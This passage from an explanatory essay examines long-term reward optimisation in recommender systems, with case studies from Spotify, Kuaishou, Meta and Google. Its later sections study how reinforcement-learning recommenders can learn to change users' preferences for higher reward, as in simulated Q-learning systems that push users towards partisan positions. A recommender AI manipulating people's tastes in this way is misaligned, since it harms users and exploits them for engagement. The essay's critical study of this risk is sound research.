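Here $n$ is the number of users in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome among users, and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. The rule gives the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

Suppose weekly podcast listening has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and recommending a history show once leads one person in 500 to listen for 50 more minutes a week. The average effect is then 0.1 minutes a week, and a test to detect it needs $16 \times 1{,}600 / 0.01$, or 2.56 million users per group. Testing 1,000 shows this way would take more than 2.5 billion users, and the results would apply to the average user rather than to people like Maya.

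The effect of a whole policy is much easier to detect than the effect of a single recommendation. If a new policy changes 100 recommendations and each adds 0.1 minutes, the total is 10 minutes and the test needs only 256 users per group. A service can therefore establish that a policy works without learning which recommendations helped. Old logs don't solve that problem, because the importance weights for two months of recommendations multiply into enormous numbers. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

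### Sharing the credit

Suppose a banner introduces Maya to the history show and a reminder brings her back a week later. She listens on 10 days if she gets both, on 2 if she gets only the banner, and on none without the banner. Removing the banner would therefore reduce her listening by 10 days, and removing the reminder would reduce it by 8. If each gets credit for that reduction, the credits add up to 18 days, although she listened on only 10.

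With the value function $Q$, there is no need to divide the total. $Q$ measures how much one choice changes the expected future, given how the rest of the app behaves, so each team gets the correct value for its own decision. When the banner team chooses a show, the app already sends reminders, so the banner is worth 10 days. When the reminder team chooses, Maya has already tried the show, so the reminder is worth 8 days.

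Each team can then improve its own part while the others stay fixed, a method called coordinate ascent. This needs no central planner, but it can miss improvements that require two changes at once. For example, if the app sent no reminders, the history show would be worth only 2 days to the banner team, which might promote a show worth 3 instead. The reminder team would then have no reason to build reminders for the history show, because nobody had tried it.

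### Spotify's stickiness model

Maystre and colleagues start from the hypothesis that recommendations help in the long run mainly by starting a habit with a particular show. Their system works like this:

1. The app summarises Maya's history with each show as a few moving averages. Each one follows $Z_{\text{new}} = \alpha Z_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)L$, where $L$ is 1 if she played the show that day and 0 if she didn't. After her first day with a show, the average with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.5 and the one with $\alpha = 0.9$ is 0.1. After six more days without listening, they are 0.008 and 0.053. Together, a fast and a slow average distinguish a recent discovery from an old habit.
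2. Existing models provide a list of numbers, $u$, that represents her general tastes.
3. A "stickiness" model predicts on how many of the next 59 days she would return to a show after first playing it. For each show, Spotify takes people who discovered it more than 60 days ago and fits a list of numbers $\theta$ so that $u \cdot \theta$ comes close to the days they returned.
4. Another existing model predicts the chance that she will play the show today if the app recommends it.

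The general formula for the value of recommending show $a$, leaving out a constant that is the same for every show, is

$$\left[P(\text{play} \mid \text{recommend } a) - P(\text{play} \mid \text{don't})\right] \times \left[1 + \gamma V_a(\text{played}) - \gamma V_a(\text{not played})\right].$$

The first bracket is the recommendation's effect on whether she plays the show today. The second is the effect of playing it today on her total days of listening, where $V_a$ is the expected number of future days with that show.

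Suppose Maya plays a news podcast nearly every morning. A recommendation raises the chance that she plays it today from 88% to 90%, and playing it adds 1.5 days in total, so the recommendation is worth 0.03 days. Recommending a history show she has drifted away from raises the chance that she plays it from 5% to 20%, and playing it adds 7 days, so that recommendation is worth 1.05 days, even though she is far less likely to play the show.

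A listener is unlikely to find a particular new show by herself today, so for shows she has never tried, Spotify treats the subtracted terms as zero and multiplies the chance of a first play by 1 plus the predicted return days. A celebrity interview show with a 10% chance and 2 return days scores 0.30. A history show with a 6% chance and 8 return days scores 0.54 and ranks first.

This division of the future into separate shows rests on several assumptions:

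- The total reward is the sum of the rewards from individual shows. Spotify's version gives one point for each day with each show.
- If the app doesn't recommend a show, Maya's future listening to it doesn't depend on which other show the app recommends instead.
- Once we know Maya's tastes and her history with a show, the way she found it doesn't affect how long she sticks with it. This is a form of the surrogacy assumption.
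- Nothing the app recommends changes her chance of leaving the service.

Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations probably have indirect effects. For example, a new show can replace an old favourite, and a bad suggestion can make someone close the app. Because of the assumption about leaving, the model also gives a recommendation no credit for keeping Maya subscribed and no penalty for driving her away.

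### Two tests on podcast listeners

Spotify first tested the system on a banner near the top of its home page. Each user got one recommendation during a week, from a short list of shows they had never played. The control policy picked the show the user was most likely to try. The researchers then tracked listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every policy in the test picked the same show, so the researchers compared outcomes among the rest.

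In this group, the new system increased minutes spent on the recommended show by 81% and days of listening by 32%, even though fewer people tried the show. The 81% doesn't account for listening that the new show replaced. If the unaffected users listened about as much as the affected ones in the control group, the gain in minutes across all users was about half as large. The stickiness predictions were based on discoveries across the whole app, yet they closely matched how long people stuck with shows they found through the banner. This supports the assumption that how people find a show doesn't affect how long they stick with it.

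A larger test gives better evidence about replacement. For nine weeks, Spotify kept a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts near the top of the home page and changed only how it ranked the podcasts.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Minutes with all podcasts in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Minutes with newly discovered podcasts in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

A discovery counted as lasting if it led to at least three days and two hours of listening in those six weeks. Total podcast listening rose, so the new shows didn't merely replace other podcasts, though they may have replaced music. The benefit took many weeks to build up, so a one-week test would have understated it.

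### Where the data savings come from

The researchers reused the banner test to measure how much their assumptions reduced the need for data. They estimated the value of the old and new policies in three ways. The first used total podcast listening over 60 days, and the second used only listening to the recommended show. The third, their own method, multiplied the share of people who tried the show by the average listening of 7,000 people who had discovered shows that way.

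Even 2.56 million recommendations were too few to tell from total listening which policy was better. The standard error for total listening was more than 350 times that of the researchers' method. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so matching the method's precision would take more than $350^2$, or over 120,000, times as much data.

Part of this saving comes from measuring only how much people listen to the new show. If a new show adds 100 minutes of listening but replaces 80 minutes of other podcasts, the true gain is 20 minutes, but this kind of method would estimate 100, however much data it had. The researchers assume that such replacement doesn't happen, and the 120,000-fold figure doesn't test that assumption. The shelf test is more reassuring because it measured total podcast listening, but it evaluated the policy as a whole, so the model could still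 be badly wrong about particular shows.

### What a habit leaves out

A reward that counts days of listening favours shows that people can play every day. A two-minute horoscope could earn 60 points in 60 days, whereas a three-part documentary might earn three, even if Maya remembers it for years. Counting minutes would instead favour long episodes. Maystre and colleagues note that a service could give each extra minute with the same show less weight. This would favour listening to several shows over listening mostly to one but, like counting days or minutes, it wouldn't measure what Maya got out of listening.

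People can also keep using a product because nothing interrupts them. In Allcott (2020), people who deactivated their Facebook accounts for an experiment reported using the mobile app about 22% less than the control group several weeks after it ended. Some of their earlier use may have been a habit that the break ended, though the break may also have shown them that they preferred other activities. A system rewarded for habitual use would have received full credit for all of that earlier use.

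Podcasts may be different, since playing an hour-long episode is a more deliberate choice than opening a feed. Spotify could test this by no longer promoting a show to some of the show's regular listeners and counting how many search for it. That would at least separate shows people seek out from shows they play because the app displays them.

### Rewarding a quick return

Kuaishou has tried to reward retention directly. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a policy that tries to shorten the time between visits:

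1. When Maya requests videos, existing models predict eight kinds of response to each candidate, such as watch time, likes and follows.
2. The policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.
3. This repeats until she leaves.
4. When she next opens the app, the system records how long she was away. The policy tries to minimise the sum of these gaps, with each later gap counting for 5% less than the one before.

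Choosing eight weights is a much smaller learning problem than choosing among millions of videos. The team doesn't discount within a visit. If it applied its discount factor of 0.95 at every request, the first choice in a visit with 50 requests would get only about 8% of the responsibility for the gap after that visit.

Maya may stay away because of an exam rather than the recommendations, so the gaps between her visits are very noisy. To reduce the noise, the system divides each gap by a rough prediction. Suppose 60% of all gaps are shorter than 20 hours, and Maya has a 25% chance of staying away longer than that. Her average gap is then at least $0.25 \times 20 = 5$ hours, and the system uses this lower limit as its prediction. If she returns after 8 hours, the system records $8/5 = 1.6$. It caps this ratio at 3 so that a two-week holiday can't dominate the training. Kuaishou also trains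 separate policies for very active and less active users, because very active users come back quickly whatever they see.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, a simple version of the method that minimised only the next gap between visits produced an average gap of 2.001 days. Counting later gaps as well reduced the average to 1.961 days, and the full method reduced it to 1.892. This comparison isolates the benefit of looking beyond the next visit, which few live tests of recommenders do, but its users were simulated.

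In the live test, the control group's weights came from a standard trial-and-error search. The differences levelled off after about 100 days:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| App openings | +0.45% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01% in retention as statistically significant. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for the next 20, and Cai and colleagues don't explain why. The policy was still learning during that time, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from a better policy and how much from changes in people's habits. The policy also received rewards for watch time and interactions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding retention.

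The time between visits is also an imperfect measure of loyalty. Someone who closes the app and reopens it five minutes later has a shorter gap than someone who watches everything in one sitting and returns the next day.

Other services use the same weights for everyone and look for the ones that maximise retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports from a workshop with seven platforms that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations. Companies have plenty of logged data, but it is biased. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that people return about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones, but having more free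 time could by itself explain both the longer sessions and the earlier returns.

### Relationships with creators, and purchases

Like Spotify's work, Kuaishou's later work follows one relationship at a time. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the future value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. It uses separate value functions for clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts, which viewers buy for creators. About 3% of the training examples include a click, but only 0.01% include a gift. The value functions therefore share part of a neural network, so that common behaviour helps it learn about rare behaviour. The policy then raises or lowers the creator's ranking score.

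Weeks can pass before Maya sees a creator again, and Kuaishou stores only a limited history for each user. It could match only 47% of interactions to the previous one with the same creator. The team therefore trained a network to predict the state of the relationship at the next interaction. The researchers prove that if this prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, the resulting error in the value is at most $L_r\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $L_r$ measures how sharply the reward changes with the state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $100\,L_r\,\epsilon$, which allows a large error in the value even when the prediction error is small. The network also learns only from users and creators who interacted again, so it may be too optimistic about first encounters, many of which lead to no further interaction.

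In a live-streaming test with more than 20 million users in the treatment group, revenue rose by 38.64% (95% interval 13.43% to 60.31%). The number of people who sent gifts each week rose by only 5.37%, so if gifts provide most of the revenue, the gain came mainly from higher spending per giver. The test didn't measure whether givers were glad to have spent the money. In a separate test on short videos, the team used the value of future viewing instead. Weekly retention rose by 0.021% and time in the app by 0.083%.

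*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at Meta in which long-run value meant conversions, such as purchases and subscriptions. The researchers used SARSA to predict conversions over about two weeks. They added this prediction to the score that decides which advertiser wins a place on the screen, and kept its share of the score below 8%. Over six weeks, with 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4% to 10%, while the number of items shown stayed about the same.

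Xu and colleagues call conversions a proxy for long-run engagement, but they don't report whether people used the service more. Their test also doesn't show that looking two weeks ahead helped. Suppose one advert ranks just above another because its advertiser bids more, although people are half as likely to buy its product. A bonus for predicted purchases would put the other advert first and raise sales, even if the prediction covered only the next hour. A fair comparison would give the control group a bonus for immediate conversions.

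### Separating immediate effects from learning

The full benefit of a better policy can take months to appear. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 28% of it. By the sample-size rule, detecting that smaller effect takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full one.

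Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, distinguish novelty, where interest in something new fades, from primacy, where engagement grows over time. A change to notification badges at Pinterest at first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

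Running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to measure such learning, because by the third month the difference between the groups combines the immediate effect of the change with what users have learned. The immediate effect can also vary with the season or with other software updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated the immediate effect from users' learning when it studied adverts on its search pages.

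Google gave one group a changed version for months. Each day, it also gave that version to a fresh random sample of people who nearly always got the normal one. An invented example with extra adverts shows how this works:

| Group | Adverts today | Adverts before | Clicks per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Normal | Normal | 10.0 |
| Fresh daily sample | Extra | Normal | 13.5 |
| Long-run group | Extra | Extra | 9.0 |

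The daily sample gets 3.5 more clicks than the control group, which is the immediate effect. The long-run group sees the same adverts on the same day as the daily sample but gets 4.5 fewer clicks because of what it has learned. A one-day test would show a 35% gain, although the lasting effect is a 10% loss.

Google can also end the test and show everyone the normal adverts. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from their past experience. For example, if the long-run group has become a third less likely to click, it will click 6.7 times per 100 pages, compared with 10 for the control group. But this method gives an answer only after the test ends, while the daily samples let the team follow the learning as it happens.

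In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper on these experiments, found that irrelevant adverts and poor landing pages taught people to ignore adverts, while good ones made people more likely to click. Google later halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

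The experiments followed browser cookies rather than people, and users who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that this bias wouldn't explain why the quality of the adverts predicted the direction of the change. The argument is good, but it rests on a small number of studies.

### When the long-run effect has the opposite sign

Reversals outside advertising are probably rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 report in which Microsoft researchers couldn't find any experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

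When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine Bing less relevant, people put more effort into refining their queries. A short test that counted searches could have made their frustration look like engagement. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

When Facebook tested ranking without some quality terms, users at first saw about 0.4% more posts, but this gain later became a loss, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Turning off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest effect. A recommender trained on the first month's data would have learned to favor clickbait, because it appeared to benefit Facebook.

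A retention test can mislead even if no user's behaviour changes over time. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that a new algorithm can retain more users during an experiment but fewer in the long run. Suppose a test includes 1,000 devoted users, 98% of whom return each week, and 1,000 casual users, 50% of whom do. A new algorithm lowers the devoted users' rate to 97% and raises the casual users' rate to 55%.

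| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Users left after 1 week | 1,480 | 1,520 |
| Users left after 3 weeks | 1,066 | 1,079 |
| Users left after 4 weeks | 985 | 977 |
| Average weeks per devoted user | 50 | 33 |
| Average weeks per casual user | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The new algorithm looks better for three weeks because casual users leave so quickly that a small improvement among them shows up immediately, while the loss among devoted users compounds over a year. Reporting the two groups separately would help if the test were large enough to detect a one-point drop.

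To catch slow effects, companies also keep holdout groups, users who don't get new features for a long time. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, describes a nine-year experiment based on one such group at Facebook. Holdout groups measure the combined effect of many changes, so a company can use them to learn that something has gone wrong, but not which change caused it.

Google's method is harder to apply to personalised recommendations. If Spotify ends a two-month test and gives everyone the same ranking software, Maya's listening history will still differ from what it would have been in the control group, so the software will recommend different podcasts to her. Any remaining difference in her behaviour will reflect both what she has learned and the data the system has collected about her. Spotify could separate the two effects by showing both groups the same fixed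 list of podcasts for a few days, but many of those recommendations would be poor.

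## The incentive to change what users want

People acquire tastes from what they watch, so a recommender trained to maximise its return may get a higher one by changing what its users like. Most recommenders are designed only to learn a user's tastes and serve them. Even the two-system model of impulsive viewing assumes that today's visit doesn't change what Maya will want tomorrow.

The argument has three steps:

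1. What Maya likes affects how she responds, so her tastes are part of the state, whether or not the log captures them.
2. What the app shows her can change what she likes, so its actions move her from one state to another.
3. Some tastes lead to more reward than others. The policy with the highest return will give up some reward now to create those tastes if the later gain is large enough.

Suppose Maya watches 10 minutes per visit when a football app shows her a varied page. If it shows her angry rants about referees, she watches only 7 minutes, but after five such visits she has come to like them and watches 14 minutes every time. Showing rants reduces her viewing by 15 minutes in total over the first five visits and increases it by 4 minutes on each later one, so her total viewing time is higher from the ninth visit on. Over 60 visits she watches 805 minutes, compared with 600 for the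 varied page.

This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software having any concept of taste. Q-learning would raise its estimated value of recommending the rants because longer viewing tends to follow them. If opera lovers watched more, the same calculation would lead a different app to teach Maya to love opera.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, express the argument as a causal diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her later responses, and then to the reward. If the system can increase its reward through this path, user tampering is "learnable". The system exploits user tampering only if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can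 observe that world outside a simulation.

### How the incentive can return to a one-step learner

A contextual bandit has no incentive to choose 7 minutes over 10, because its calculation leaves out the later 14 minutes. It may still change Maya's tastes by accident, for instance through the feedback loop of training on its own choices.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, argue that a one-step objective hides the incentive without removing it. Changing users would still improve performance, and a different training procedure might find that out. They tested this with a simple game in which an agent's reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

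| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately than cooperating, so a one-step learner should defect. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating, like showing the rants, sacrifices reward now for a better state later.

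Ordinary one-step learners defected almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. Agents that happened to cooperate were in a better state at selection time, so they were copied more often.

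Even without selection, one-step Q-learning kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which earns 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which earns −0.5. Because the agent couldn't observe the state, the benefit of having cooperated earlier looked like a benefit of cooperating now. A service that retrains on its own logs could make the same mistake. If its data on users doesn't include their growing taste for rants, a one-step model may attribute the longer viewing to the rants themselves and show them to everyone.

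Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often when they liked the top article. With 20 recommenders and a round of selection every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner than without selection, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and usually only one type remained after a few hundred steps. The researchers built the simulation to allow such shifts, so the result concerns only the extra shift from selection. That extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

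One attempted remedy was to move each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would inherit the benefits of its actions. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

Companies routinely select among models. If a service tests ten one-step rankers for three months and launches the one with the most viewing, it selects for anything that raises viewing over that period, including changes in users' tastes. This pressure is probably weak, because selection in the game had the strongest effect with large populations and frequent rounds, whereas a company compares few rankers over such long periods.

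### Simulated users whose tastes can move

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system to recommend 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system earned a point for each click. One of the five simulated users, "strong left", initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles, 10% of centrist articles and 10% of right-wing articles. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

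For the left-wing users, the system learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed mainly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. For roughly the second half of the session, it showed left-wing ones. With the strongly left-wing user, showing eight right-wing articles would lose about 2.4 expected clicks. If those articles raised the click rate to the limit, 15 later left-wing articles would gain about 5.3. The system did the reverse with right-wing users and catered to the centrist's existing preferences, which it couldn't usefully change. It also used the strategy on four users who hadn't been part of its training.

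A much cruder policy, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the source with the best click rate so far, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly produced manipulative policies when a less manipulative one would have done about as well. But it also means manipulation added little reward, even in a simulation designed to permit it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract and shows little about how tampering would look on a real service.

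Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes before launch and train a system to avoid them. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a list $x_t$, so that $u_t^\top x_t$ is the item's value to the user. Their method works like this:

1. A neural network reads what past users saw and chose, and estimates their preferences at the next step.
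2. An assumed choice model converts those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people chose.
3. To evaluate a new policy, the researchers simulate its recommendations and the users' choices, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next preferences.
4. They also simulate a recommender that picks at random, and call the resulting changes in preferences "natural" shifts.

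The new training objective then counts each item three times, once by the user's current preferences, once by her initial ones and once by the natural ones:

$$E\left[\sum_t \left(u_t + u_0 + u_t^{\text{natural}}\right)^\top x_t\right].$$

If the system makes Maya love rants, the rants score well by her current preferences but may score badly by the other two measures. The table shows the results when the researchers trained and scored the policies using the simulated users' true preferences.

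| Policy | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the one-step policy, but it drove users towards a single region of tastes, and what they watched had no value by their original preferences. The one-step policy moved users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty prevented most of the shift but lost 30% of the engagement that reinforcement learning had achieved. The penalised policy's high sum is expected because it was trained on that sum.

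A real service would have to estimate users' preferences. When the researchers trained the policies in their learned simulator, the penalised one still scored far higher on users' true preferences, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36. The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one, giving it an estimated score of 7.17, more than twice its true score.

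These users were designed to be easy to manipulate. They adopted whatever preferences they expected to be convenient, and certain tastes made their choices more predictable, which made them easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that the incentive would lead reinforcement learning to change what users want, and that not all real settings will have this property. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones. It would count against an app that introduced Maya to jazz if random recommendations would never have done so.

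### Which self should judge

Any such penalty depends on whose preferences deserve protection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give the MDP a different reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind $\theta$, which covers the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change both the situation and the reward function used to evaluate it.

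In their main example, Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories, now or in the future, even if he later comes to believe them. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer who always wants more. His reaction to the first scores −100 and his reaction to each later one scores +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Reinforcement learning on clicks or watch time adds up reactions in this way.

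No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the changed one. Most people would side with the original Bob, but they would be judging from the story, because the numbers could be exactly the same if the system had instead introduced him to a kind of exercise that he hated at first and came to love.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge:

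| What the system maximises | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, judged by the user at that moment | It pays to create users who are easier to please. |
| All rewards, judged by the user at the end | Earlier objections don't count at all, so the incentive is even stronger. |
| All rewards, judged by the user at the start | The system ignores later changes of mind and may work to reverse them. |
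| Rewards judged by the preferences the user would have had without the system | The system can't help people to improve on those preferences, and may still influence them. |
| Rewards judged at each moment, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing. |
| The immediate reward only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan for anything useful. |
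| Rewards judged by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user. |
| An efficient policy that every possible version of the user likes at least as much as doing nothing | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies. |

Letting a user's earlier self decide what to recommend can tie the system to outdated preferences. An app might still recommend the boy band Maya loved at thirteen because its model of her tastes dates from then. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem with rewarding a system according to an old model of the user, who might since have developed an interest in politics on her own.

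Following a user's earlier wishes can also require changing the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it.

Surveys, which seemed to be a good remedy for engagement rewards, rely on the later self's judgment. Asking Maya the next morning whether she is glad she watched is a useful check on a system trained on a different reward. But if her answer becomes the reward, and she gives it after months of recommendations, the system can also score well by changing what she is glad about.

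The last answer in the table is the most cautious. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \;\ge\; E_{\text{inaction}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

This would permit a language course that Maya values both before and after taking it. But a user has many possible future selves, and almost anything might draw an objection from at least one of them. It's also unclear what inaction means for a media app, which has to show something. A random feed, a chronological feed and a blank screen would each protect different preferences.

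Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive answer exists. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### What a deployed system could learn

In the football example, a system has to look at least nine visits ahead before showing the rants increases its total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user with two possible sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is certain and permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best achievable without it, a system that judges each moment by the user's preferences at that moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

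Most deployed systems don't plan that far ahead. YouTube's REINFORCE model counted rewards only hours ahead, and OneRec's reward covers one video. A short horizon has risks too, because it leaves out the long-term harm of clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Two of the systems described earlier use longer time horizons. Spotify's podcast model considers listening over 60 days and favours shows that become habits, so it changes what people listen to by design. Kuaishou's retention policy is optimised to shorten the gaps between visits, which rewards it for creating compulsive habits as well as enjoyable ones. But it can adjust only eight ranking weights, so it has coarse control over what any one person sees.

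Even with a long horizon, a recommender can learn to change what users want only if its data show what changes them, and existing recommenders rarely try the sequences of recommendations that a deliberate campaign would need. If an app showed rants on a random 10% of visits, only one user in 100,000 would see them on all five visits in a given run.

Real logs contain more such runs, but mostly among people who already liked rants, so a learner might wrongly estimate that rants create devoted viewers. It would then recommend rants to produce a change in taste that doesn't happen, annoying people without making them more engaged. Confounding makes successful manipulation harder to learn, but the resulting policy can still do harm.

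### The "addiction machine"

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2019 through a New York Times article, "The Making of a YouTube Radical". It described YouTube's new algorithm, Reinforce, as a long-term addiction machine. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), the reporter, Kevin Roose, said his biggest breakthrough was finding a recording of a talk by Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain. The New Statesman quotes Chen as saying, "We can really lead the users towards a different state".

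"State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, so Chen's remark is less sinister than it sounds to an outsider. But a user's state includes her tastes, and Chen was contrasting this approach with recommending familiar content, so the remark is good evidence that the team hoped to broaden what people watched.

The incentive to change what users want isn't evidence that the system succeeded in doing so, or that it made anyone addicted. The published tests measured viewing time and videos viewed. They didn't measure whether users' preferences changed, whether people had trouble stopping, or whether they moved towards extreme videos. Rawat notes that the paper charts effects over five days but doesn't compare earlier and later versions of the model as it kept retraining.

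The article's text in the AI Incident Database also cites evidence about YouTube as a whole. In an analysis of far-right chat rooms by the investigative site Bellingcat, members named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. But these accounts don't distinguish the influence of Reinforce from that of YouTube's other recommenders, its search engine or links from elsewhere.

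### Experiments with real people

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether recommendations change political attitudes. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four options taken from YouTube's recommendations. One group was offered two videos from each side, while the other was offered three that matched the side of the last video and one that opposed it.

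The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. Compared with people of the same ideology who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The experiments could reliably detect attitude shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost all the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. In one study, however, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

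These results don't support the simulation in which opposing views drive people further towards their own side. If that effect were strong, balanced recommendations should have made committed participants more extreme than slanted recommendations did, but the one significant effect among these participants was in the opposite direction.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Attitudes again changed little. YouTube's real recommendations didn't become more extreme from one video to the next, although the researchers collected them after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

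Sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or among a small number of susceptible people. Preferences other than political attitudes also matter in recommendation. Maya could come to crave videos about gun control without changing her mind about guns.

Longer exposure on X had a clearer effect. In the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 11.7% of the people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. This is good evidence that a deployed recommender can change people, and that the change can persist through the accounts they follow.

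A study found that X's algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions, but it doesn't show that the system learned to do this because it raised its reward. X's formula adds up predicted responses to a single post, and a ranker can promote conservative posts just because they get replies today. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* adds that owners' preferences may lead platforms to influence users differently, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

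*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that when the video platform randomly promoted sleep reminders, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks. The recommender had learned from how people responded to the reminders and changed the mix of videos in their feeds, so a temporary campaign had a lasting effect that nobody planned. But the system may only have discovered tastes that people already had, which would increase viewing without changing what they wanted.

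The same ambiguity affects an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Better recommendations increased both total viewing and users' reliance on recommendations. Users may have become more dependent on the system, or the recommendations may just have become more worth following.

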